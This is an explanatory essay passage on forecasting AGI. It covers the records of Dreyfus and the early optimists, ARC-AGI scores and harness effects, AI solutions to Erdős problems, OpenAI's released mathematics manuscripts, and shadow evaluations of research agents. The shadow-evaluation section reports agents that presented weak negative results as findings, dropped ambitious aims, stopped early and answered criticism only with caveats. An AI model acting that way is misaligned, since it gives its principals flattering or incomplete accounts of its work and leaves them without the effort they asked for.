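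Dreyfus also explained the difficulty by arguing that a strong player sees at once which few moves deserve thought, whereas a program has to count through the alternatives, whose number grows exponentially. He was right about people, but Deep Blue counted through about 200 million positions a second, and that was enough to win. AlphaZero, 20 years later, played more like Dreyfus's human expert. It examined about a thousandth as many positions a second as the best conventional program and still beat it, because training had taught it which moves were promising. However, it ran on digital hardware, and Dreyfus had concluded in 1965 that intelligence would eventually need machines that weren't digital.

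Dreyfus did better on rule-based AI. In the 1980s, companies built *expert systems*, programs made of rules that engineers collected from specialists. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes how these programs often failed in new situations because the specialists had relied on common sense they didn't know they were using. This is roughly the problem Dreyfus had identified.

Dreyfus correctly identified the limits of one method but wrongly applied them to computers in general. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", but by 2014 computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Armstrong and colleagues point out that he didn't foresee researchers finding new methods. People who say that LLMs lack something could make the same mistake by concluding that all machines lack it.

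Armstrong and his co-authors draw predictions from Searle's Chinese room, although Searle assumed that the program would behave perfectly. One is that symbolic programs such as SHRDLU, which moved simulated blocks and used words like "red" and "big", would not lead to AI, because the words were only labels. That prediction has held up. Another is that a team using brain-like components would be more likely to build AI than one using ordinary computers. It was too early to judge this in 2014. LLMs run on ordinary chips, so the prediction looks wrong so far, unless an artificial neural network counts as brain-like.

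### The optimists' deadlines

The optimists' record begins with the meeting at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. In 1955 its organisers proposed that ten people spend two months on problems such as language, abstract concepts and machines that improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one. Armstrong and colleagues think this was the most credible forecast available at the time, because the organisers included some of the world's leading experts on computing and had broken the problem into sensible parts. The forecast was still far too optimistic. Computers could already do mathematics that only highly trained people could do, so the organisers had no particular reason to think that understanding English would be much harder.

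Individual forecasters were bolder. Mitchell collects several examples:

| Forecaster | Year | What would happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines do any work a person can | 1980 |
| Claude Shannon | 1961 | A laboratory produces something close to a science-fiction robot | 1971–1976 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | Researchers largely solve the problem of creating AI | Within a generation |
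| Shane Legg | 2008 | AI passes human level | Mid-2020s |

The first three missed by decades. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came much closer, and some people would say he was right. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of Astra that people might look back on it as the moment AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Moravec forecast hardware much better than machine intelligence. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that supercomputers would match the brain's computing power by 2010. By his own estimate of the brain's power, they did so in the early 2000s, but nobody had a program that could use that power to think like a person. Armstrong and colleagues would call the hardware progress *grind*, achievable with enough work and money, and the development of such a program *insight*, which requires new ideas. Insight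 is hard to predict, whereas grind is fairly predictable because the efforts of many engineers average out.

Armstrong and his co-authors found a similar pattern in Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about the technology of 2009. Nine volunteers assessed 172 of the predictions, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". The researchers consider this impressive because many of the predictions were specific. But a review that Kurzweil commissioned counted 102 of 108 as correct. The researchers therefore trust his method of extending trends in computing more than his judgement.

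They also analysed 95 dates for human-level AI published between 1950 and 2012. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' forecasts and 27 for everyone else's. More than a third of all the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. The failed forecasts looked much like those whose dates hadn't yet arrived. These forecasts all predate LLMs, so they show how people forecast when they had little feedback. Forecasters now get new results every month, which ought to help, but those results don't show how far away human-level AI is.

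Simply counting failed claims is unfair to the critics. In the discussion of *AI prediction case study 2*, an earlier version of the analysis of Dreyfus, one reader notes that we can test the claim that computers will never do something, but not the claim that they will do it some day. A single machine can refute the first claim, though no amount of waiting can confirm it, and no amount of waiting can refute the second. Claims with dates are easier to compare, and the early critics did better on these, since someone who bet against Simon, Shannon and Minsky would have won every time.

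### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks optimists keep making the same four mistakes. The first is to assume that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any impressive program is a step towards AGI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Deep Blue's methods, for example, contributed very little to LLMs.

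People also assume that what is easy for them is easy for machines. According to *Moravec's paradox*, it is comparatively easy to give a computer an adult's ability at draughts or intelligence tests, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Moravec's explanation is that perception and movement evolved over a billion years and now work so well that we don't notice how complicated they are. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that we could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Mitchell thinks Ng made the same mistake, because the brain does a lot in that second.

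The third fallacy concerns names. In 1976 Drew McDermott complained that programmers called the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell extends the complaint to tests with names like "reading comprehension", because a program can often pass them by using a shortcut. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen found that language models that did well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another had largely learned to answer yes when the sentences shared the same words. For example, the models would answer that "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor".

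The last mistake, in Mitchell's view, is to think that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites evidence that abstract thought depends on the body and emotions, and gives Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power as an example that leaves both out.

In mid-2021 Mitchell named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder to build than people expected. ChatGPT came out the next year, and Waymo's cars now carry passengers without a driver. Housekeeping robots have been slower to arrive, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. Mitchell's first fallacy is to treat success at a narrow task as progress toward general intelligence. It fits LLMs less well than Deep Blue, because one LLM can translate, program and solve mathematical problems. And an optimist who commits all four fallacies has a weak argument for an early date,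 but the date could still be right.

### A test of learning something new

In 2019, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to avoid the problem of shortcuts. The puzzles isolate the ability to learn a new task from a few examples. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid contains green lines, some of which form closed loops. The second grid is the same except that the squares inside the loops are yellow.

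Most people see a puzzle's rule quickly. They need only basic ideas such as "object" and "inside", so knowing a lot of facts doesn't help. Remembering the answers to other puzzles doesn't help either, because each puzzle has its own rule. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

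For years LLMs did very badly on François Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. In a podcast that year, Chollet said that LLMs were a dead end for reaching AGI and that OpenAI had set progress back by 5 to 10 years (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). That December, an early version of o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, scored 75.7%. Chollet called the result surprising and important, and said people would have to revise their intuitions about AI.

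The foundation then released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules. The version of o3 that OpenAI sold to the public scored 3% on it. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the grids with small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to press buttons, see what changes and work out how to win.

| Test | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | 0% |
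| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The figures for ARC-AGI-3 aren't simply the share of games that a model wins. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, each game has several levels, and the score for finishing a level is

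(human actions / model's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, it scores 25% for that level, and if it needs 100, it scores 1%. This penalises a model that wins by trying everything. The formula ignores how much the model computes between actions, and also how much experience it had in training, so it measures sample efficiency only within the game.

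By September, Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that at first seemed to have found a lasting weakness. Some weeks after the test's release, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The blog post that reported these two scores was titled *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, which was true at the time.

### Why Astra has two scores

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games with a different *harness*, the software around a model that determines what tools it can use and what information it keeps between requests. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

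Memory made more difference than extra reasoning did. With its reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points higher than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly because of the standard harness.

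The lower score is better for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. But the higher score is arguably more relevant to whether machines can learn an unfamiliar game, because the human players also kept their train of thought between moves.

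A harness can also include strategies that people worked out, in which case a high score is weak evidence of the model's own ability. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. OpenAI's harness doesn't seem to have this problem. ARC Prize, which ran the tests, describes only general ways of managing memory, with no strategies for particular games, although Live Science reports a complaint that Astra's scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation.

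Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's staff expected machines to lack people's efficiency, so that even an AI that finished a game would need many more actions than a person. With its memory preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation now thinks the leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people. But the median is a fairly easy standard to beat. When the test was released, The Decoder reported that the human standard was the second-best of ten first-time players.

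Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet said in September that progress had been twice as fast as he expected, and that he moved his AGI forecast earlier, but it doesn't give the new date. Less than a year before, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) had said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". He could still defend that claim more easily than his remark that LLMs are a dead end, because pretraining is only the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and developers have since added a great deal of other training.

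### Did the machine acquire the ability, or did the test never need it?

When a machine passes a test that critics thought would require a missing ingredient, either the machine has acquired the ingredient or the test never required it. The second explanation is sometimes clearly correct, even though critics who choose it can seem to be making excuses. Deep Blue, for example, hadn't acquired general intelligence. Its engineers could explain how it chose its moves, and it could only play chess.

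The evidence from Astra is mixed. The model worked out hidden rules in games that it presumably hadn't seen. Its notes give some idea of how, since they use a compact shorthand it invented for where objects were, what each control did and which actions to take next. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, finds this "extraordinarily vindicating" because he has argued for years that AI needs to build symbolic models of the world, and he thinks Astra succeeded partly by doing so. But he says nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

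ARC Prize agrees that its games are limited. Their rules never change at random, each has a definite goal, and they all share one format. Astra also scored the same as Sol at launch on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and did worse on some tasks, including banking support. If Astra had become much better at learning in general, one might expect it to improve almost everywhere. The index result is only weak evidence against such a gain, since many of the tests depend more on existing knowledge than on learning, and Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a harder version the day after the launch.

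Another possibility is that developers trained their models on similar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's results, concludes that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by the knowledge in their training. It warns of a new kind of contamination, in which a model that hasn't seen a test's answers still does well because it has learned so much about that kind of problem. Four of the largest AI companies were already publishing their ARC-AGI scores, so they had a strong incentive to prepare for the tests.

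To show that this is what happened, critics need to explain how the machine passed in a way that also predicts where it will fail. McCoy and his colleagues predicted that if their models were only matching words, the models would fail on sentences that share words but differ in meaning, and they did. Similarly, if Astra has learned mainly about games in ARC Prize's format, it should do much worse on new games that people find equally easy but that look and work differently. If it does just as well on the new games, this explanation is probably wrong.

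What people said before they saw the result also matters. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, Chollet said any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. His foundation said at the same time that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. The foundation can therefore call Astra a major advance and deny that it is AGI without changing its position. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, calls the model "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". By the standard set in March, that isn't enough to support OpenAI's claim that the AGI era has begun.

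Some sceptics used the earlier puzzles less carefully. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives models' poor results on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as one of its reasons, and describes the tests as a deliberately low bar. The forecast may still be right, but that reason no longer holds. Another contributor to the forum argued that a system that fails ARC-AGI-2 isn't AGI, while a system that passes might not be either. This is consistent, because passing could be necessary without being sufficient. But if failing the test is evidence that something is missing, passing it must be at least some evidence that less is missing than before.

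Each new version of ARC-AGI supported the critics at first. When o3's score fell to 3% on harder puzzles of the same kind, it was reasonable to conclude that it hadn't learned to handle new problems in general. But the weakness didn't last. Models took five years to beat the first version, about 16 months to beat the second and about six months to beat the third. Progress may have sped up partly because companies worked hard on a famous test, so a weakness that nobody is paid to fix could last much longer.

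## How should recent results change the odds between the views?

A new AI result should shift a forecaster's odds towards whichever view made it more likely beforehand. If the result was equally likely under every view, it shouldn't shift the odds at all, however impressive it is.

Suppose she gives a 30% chance that present methods suffice for AGI. She thinks that some result, such as an AI completing a month-long project alone, has a probability of 0.8 this year if they suffice and 0.4 if they don't. So she expects to see it with a probability of

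0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Present methods suffice in 0.24 of that 0.52, so if the result arrives, her estimate rises from 30% to 0.24 / 0.52, or about 46%. Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters, so 0.08 and 0.04 would have had the same effect.

How far this moves her forecast depends on what she thinks is missing if present methods don't suffice. Anna and Ben gave AGI a 75% chance within 10 years if present methods suffice, 53% if one idea is missing and 8% if three are. With those figures, her chance of AGI within 10 years is:

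| If present methods don't suffice | Before | If the result arrives | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea is missing | 59% | 63% | 55% |
| Three ideas are missing | 28% | 39% | 16% |

The same evidence changes her forecast by 4 points in the first row and 11 in the second. In the first row, she already expects the missing idea fairly soon, so her forecast doesn't depend much on whether human-level AI requires it.

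The last column is easy to forget because nobody reports a result that didn't happen. If the year passes without the result, her 30% should fall to 12.5%, because anyone who would count a success in favour of scaling has to count its absence against it.

### What each view predicts

To use this method, forecasters need predictions that differ between the views. Three things that people do at work seem to separate them best:

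| View | Original ideas | Long projects without supervision | Learning on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-computational ingredient | Penrose: no real mathematical insight. Searle and Seth: no prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Undiscovered principle | Rare, and mostly minor | Failure once a project leaves familiar ground | Poor, whatever notes or tools developers add |
| Wrong architecture | Possible where one step follows predictably from another | Failure from poor planning and accumulated errors | Poor until someone builds the missing part |
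| Scaling | More and more common | Steadily longer projects | Notes and retraining increasingly make up for it |

Thane Ruthenis (2025) is one of the few people who have made predictions this specific. In *A Bear Case*, he argued that known methods won't lead to AGI and that a few more insights will probably bring it in 5 to 15 years. He predicted that training LLMs with rewards wouldn't help much outside tasks whose results are easy to check. He also expected agents to lose track of projects as they became complicated, and reports of AI making discoveries by itself to turn out misleading or cherry-picked.

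Ruthenis also thought that if longer reasoning led to AI "solving" mathematics, which he didn't expect, that might invalidate his other predictions. But he mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2025, so he had no reason to change his view when they did well on it.

Byrnes makes a stronger claim about learning than most critics do. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he points out that there are 8 billion copies of roughly one brain design, and that a person who wants to do industrial design can just learn it. Someone given a new kind of remote-controlled robot quickly gets better at using it within a few hours. He expects a real AGI to learn new jobs in the same way, without people or other AIs doing development work for each one. If AI companies no longer needed to train models for particular skills, he would have to concede a lot.

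Mathematics is a stronger test of Benson-Tilsen's view than of LeCun's. Benson-Tilsen predicted that LLMs wouldn't come up with many concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, while LeCun already accepts that LLMs are good at mathematics.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Some of the unsolved ones proved easy once anyone made an effort, so an AI solving an Erdős problem is weak evidence by itself. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems that Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose as especially difficult and interesting. All were open in August 2026, and a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom's rough estimate is that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of this calibre.

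Epoch AI let each model try every problem once, and ended the attempt when it had cost $300 or taken 72 hours. The model had to write its proof or disproof in *Lean*, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The model had no internet access, but it could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. It found a counterexample to one conjecture in 15 hours and proved another in 16. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Epoch AI then tried Astra again with larger budgets and different setups, which brought the total to five solved problems, for more than $220,000 of compute altogether.

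The extra attempts also show that luck played a limited part. Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five problems it solved, and failed in all 172 attempts at other problems. This pattern fits Ruthenis's picture of an LLM's abilities as scattered points close to its training data. But a good human mathematician can also solve some problems repeatedly and fail at others every time, so a supporter of scaling would have expected the same pattern.

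The requirement to use Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics, because a model could find the right idea and still score zero if it couldn't write the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, about distances between points, the written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite.

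By 29 October, people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI counts every solution, whether or not AI was involved, but many came from a single OpenAI release. The rise from 5 to 17 in two months shows that the 3% score at the September launch greatly understated what AI could do by October, but it isn't a trend to extrapolate, because it involved a different model and budget.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

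OpenAI began training the model behind that release on 28 August. Three and a half weeks later, the company claimed in its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It also claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

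The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. So the release provides evidence about original ideas but little evidence about long projects. The Navier–Stokes work was longer and used a large swarm of agents. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that it took about 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and checking.

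Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, hypotheses, statements or citations. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version may contain serious errors.

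If the main results correspond to the 372 problems, about 156 of them have been checked in Lean. Those alone would be far more new mathematics than Ruthenis or Benson-Tilsen seem to have expected by 2026.

A Lean proof is reliable only if the statement it proves is the intended one. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, though a different one from the paper's. The mismatch makes the proof harder for mathematicians to understand, but a valid proof would still show forecasters that a machine can solve such a problem, even if nobody had explained the proof.

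The results OpenAI left out are a harder problem. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The 372 problems are about 9% of the 4,000. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve, because without them nobody can tell whether the 9% were typical or unusually easy. Bloom's list avoids this problem because he chose it before anyone knew which problems would be solved.

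Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. Choosing a good question is part of what people mean by originality, so if the mathematicians are right, this would count in the model's favour. But a model that picks its own questions could also pick ones it can answer.

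On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how quickly algorithms can solve certain problems. OpenAI said it had verified the disproof in Lean, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*. Another result extends the Kakeya conjecture, about rotating a needle in a small space, from three dimensions to any number. The third concerns the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. OpenAI gave that 1,147-page proof to a committee of physicists, who kept it private at first.

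When the committee released the proof about a month later, Peter Woit (2026), a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argued in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the claim to have solved half of a Millennium Prize problem was untrue. He noted that the committee had mostly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the written claims, and he saw few of the new ideas the subject needs.

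Woit's complaint matters more for the dispute about the mind than the withdrawn papers do. A proof of an open problem is new by definition, but its author might have found it by combining known techniques skilfully and patiently. Benson-Tilsen's prediction was about new concepts, and mathematicians haven't had time to find out how many these proofs contain. Melissa Lee of Monash University says a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. It is also unclear how much of the Navier–Stokes solution came from the model. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the problem, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

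The results count most heavily against Penrose. He thought mathematical understanding was the clearest example of something no computer could do. He could reply that the model proves theorems without understanding them. But that would mean proving theorems doesn't require understanding, and his view would no longer give a reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

### Two rejected papers

Most tests of whether AI can do AI research ask an agent to improve a score, and a program checks whether it has. Agents have already beaten experts at some of these tasks, including training small language models efficiently. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, wanted to test the parts of research that have no automatic check. They call their method a *shadow evaluation*:

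1. The researchers find a strong paper that isn't yet public, so that the agent can't look up the answer.
2. They give the agent the paper's central question but none of its findings.
3. The agent plans the work, runs experiments and writes its own paper.
4. The authors of the original paper grade the result as they would a conference submission.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for its own computation, more for experiments, and full access to the web. It did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers:

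| | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |

The agents scored highest for originality. They understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They used less than half of their computing credit and stopped with hours left, even though their papers didn't meet their own standard for success.

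Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A new research assistant who did this would probably learn within a few weeks to redo the experiment instead.

Kirgis and his colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The sample is only two papers, and the graders, who had spent months on their own approach, knew that an AI had written them. Bias could explain a slightly low mark, but both graders gave clear rejections and were confident in them. Nobody gave human researchers the same six days, though, so the test doesn't show how well a person would have done in that time.

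Each view can explain these failures. Byrnes could say that judgement about what to try next is part of the missing core. Patel could say that the agents had no lasting way to learn from their mistakes. A supporter of scaling could say that developers haven't yet trained models much on projects lasting several days, and that the models' judgement will improve with more of this training. The result lowers the odds on scaling only slightly, because many of its supporters wouldn't have expected success in mid-2026.

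Together with the mathematics results, the failures fit Ruthenis's prediction that progress wouldn't spread far beyond easily checked tasks, but they also fit the belief that such tasks simply come first. To tell which is right, researchers would have to repeat the test with newer models. OpenAI's mathematical model began training after Kirgis and his colleagues published their paper, so we are comparing a newer model on mathematics with older ones on research. The gap was temporary if later agents get papers accepted, but critics will have a much better case if those agents go on proving theorems and failing shadow evaluations for years.

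Neither set of results is a good test of learning on the job. The longest of these attempts lasted six days, and Astra's success at ARC Prize's unfamiliar games required learning over a much shorter period than a job does.

### What the evidence does to Anna and Ben

Anna and Ben, who are invented, can now update their forecasts. The probabilities below are also invented, but they are based on the arguments above. The first column is for mathematical results on this scale by the end of October 2026, and the second is for both research papers being rejected.

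| Hypothesis | Mathematics | Rejections | Anna: before, after | Ben: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods are enough | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40%, 50% | 10%, 17% |
| One idea is missing | 0.3 | 0.8 | 40%, 40% | 30%, 41% |
| Three ideas are missing | 0.15 | 0.9 | 15%, 8% | 40%, 31% |
| No program can do it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5%, 2% | 20%, 10% |

Each new weight is the old one multiplied by both probabilities, then scaled so that the column adds up to 100%. Anna's estimate of the chance of AGI within 10 years rises from 52% to 59%, and Ben's from 27% to 37%. Ben's changes more because he had put more weight on the hypotheses that predicted the results poorly. The gap between their estimates shrinks from 25 points to 22.

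Ben might object that solving problems like Bloom's doesn't require whatever machines lack. In that case, the mathematical results should be equally probable under every hypothesis, and only the rejected papers should change his forecast, which falls from 27% to 24%. So two people can read the same news, calculate correctly, and revise their forecasts in opposite directions. The objection is more convincing if it was made before the results came out, as LeCun more or less did.

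Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. One release accounts for many of the solutions to both Bloom's problems and OpenAI's manuscripts, so the two are not fully separate successes. If Ben multiplied by the mathematics column twice, his forecast would rise to 50%. Astra's score on the games isn't fully independent either, since the same company trained both models within a few months.

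### Could AI find the missing piece?

The calculations so far assume that people have to find whatever is missing. Kirgis and colleagues note that many forecasts of explosive progress, including one by Cunningham and colleagues in 2026, depend on a feedback loop in which AI does AI research, and the better AI that results speeds up the research. An LLM that lacks something essential could then still bring AGI soon by helping to discover what is missing.

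AI companies already report some help of this kind. In July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and his colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page technical report, called a system card, doesn't mention this contribution. Speeding up a known procedure also doesn't show that a model can discover a new one.

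Byrnes rejects the objection that LLMs will find the next paradigm. He expects LLMs to be helpful research tools, but in the same way as Google or PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. Researchers have always had such tools, and he doesn't think LLMs are fundamentally different.

His 2025 comparison of LLMs to search engines looks weaker now that an LLM has answered an open question in mathematics from one prompt, which no search engine has done. His own view of AI research also implies that LLMs could contribute more than he allows. He thinks the main bottleneck to AGI is the work researchers do by experimenting with small models, and that the right design would need very little compute. Agents that can do all the engineering could run many such experiments cheaply.

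AI systems may not be able to decide which experiments are worth running. Ruthenis doubted that faster checking of conjectures would produce new paradigms even in mathematics, because it isn't easy to check whether an idea will start one. Nobody can state the missing principle of intelligence exactly, the way a mathematician can state a theorem for a model to prove. The agents in the shadow evaluations also dropped their most ambitious aims within hours, whereas people worked on neural networks for decades before the networks were very useful.

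A calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each missing idea takes 10 years on average, half of it spent on engineering and half on working out what to try. If AI speeds up only the engineering, the second half still takes 5 years. Using the earlier formula for ideas that have to come in sequence, the chance of AGI within 10 years is:

| What AI speeds up | One idea missing | Three ideas missing |
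|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 8% |
| Engineering, 2 times | 74% | 15% |
| Engineering, 20 times | 85% | 30% |
| Engineering, 200 times | 86% | 32% |
| Engineering 20 times, working out what to try 2 times | 97% | 70% |

Increasing the engineering speedup from 20 times to 200 times adds almost nothing, because engineering already takes so little of the total time. Doubling the speed at which researchers have good ideas adds 40 points if three ideas are missing. The even split between engineering and thinking is a guess, but any fixed share of the work that AI can't speed up limits progress in a similar way. For people who think several ideas are missing, measurements of coding uplift will therefore become less informative as the uplift grows.

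Current AI can help most with research based on the wrong-architecture view, because LeCun and others can already tell a coding agent roughly what to build. Benson-Tilsen thinks coming up with the ideas is the slow part, so he has much less reason to move his forecast earlier when coding agents improve.

On the strongest view, no program can do what a mind does, so AI researchers can't find one. If Penrose is right, they could still help by working on the physics he thinks we need and on a device that uses it. That would shorten the wait for an artificial mind, but not for AGI in software.

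The possibility that AI will help find the missing ideas matters about as much to Ben's forecast as all the evidence of 2026. If he decided that AI would halve the wait for each of three missing ideas and changed nothing else, his updated 37% would rise to about 45%. Byrnes says he isn't sure he would care if LLMs found the new paradigm almost by themselves, because he is mainly worried about what happens afterwards, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know the date. Researchers could study the question directly by running shadow evaluations on papers whose main contribution is a new idea and seeing whether agents ever think of it.
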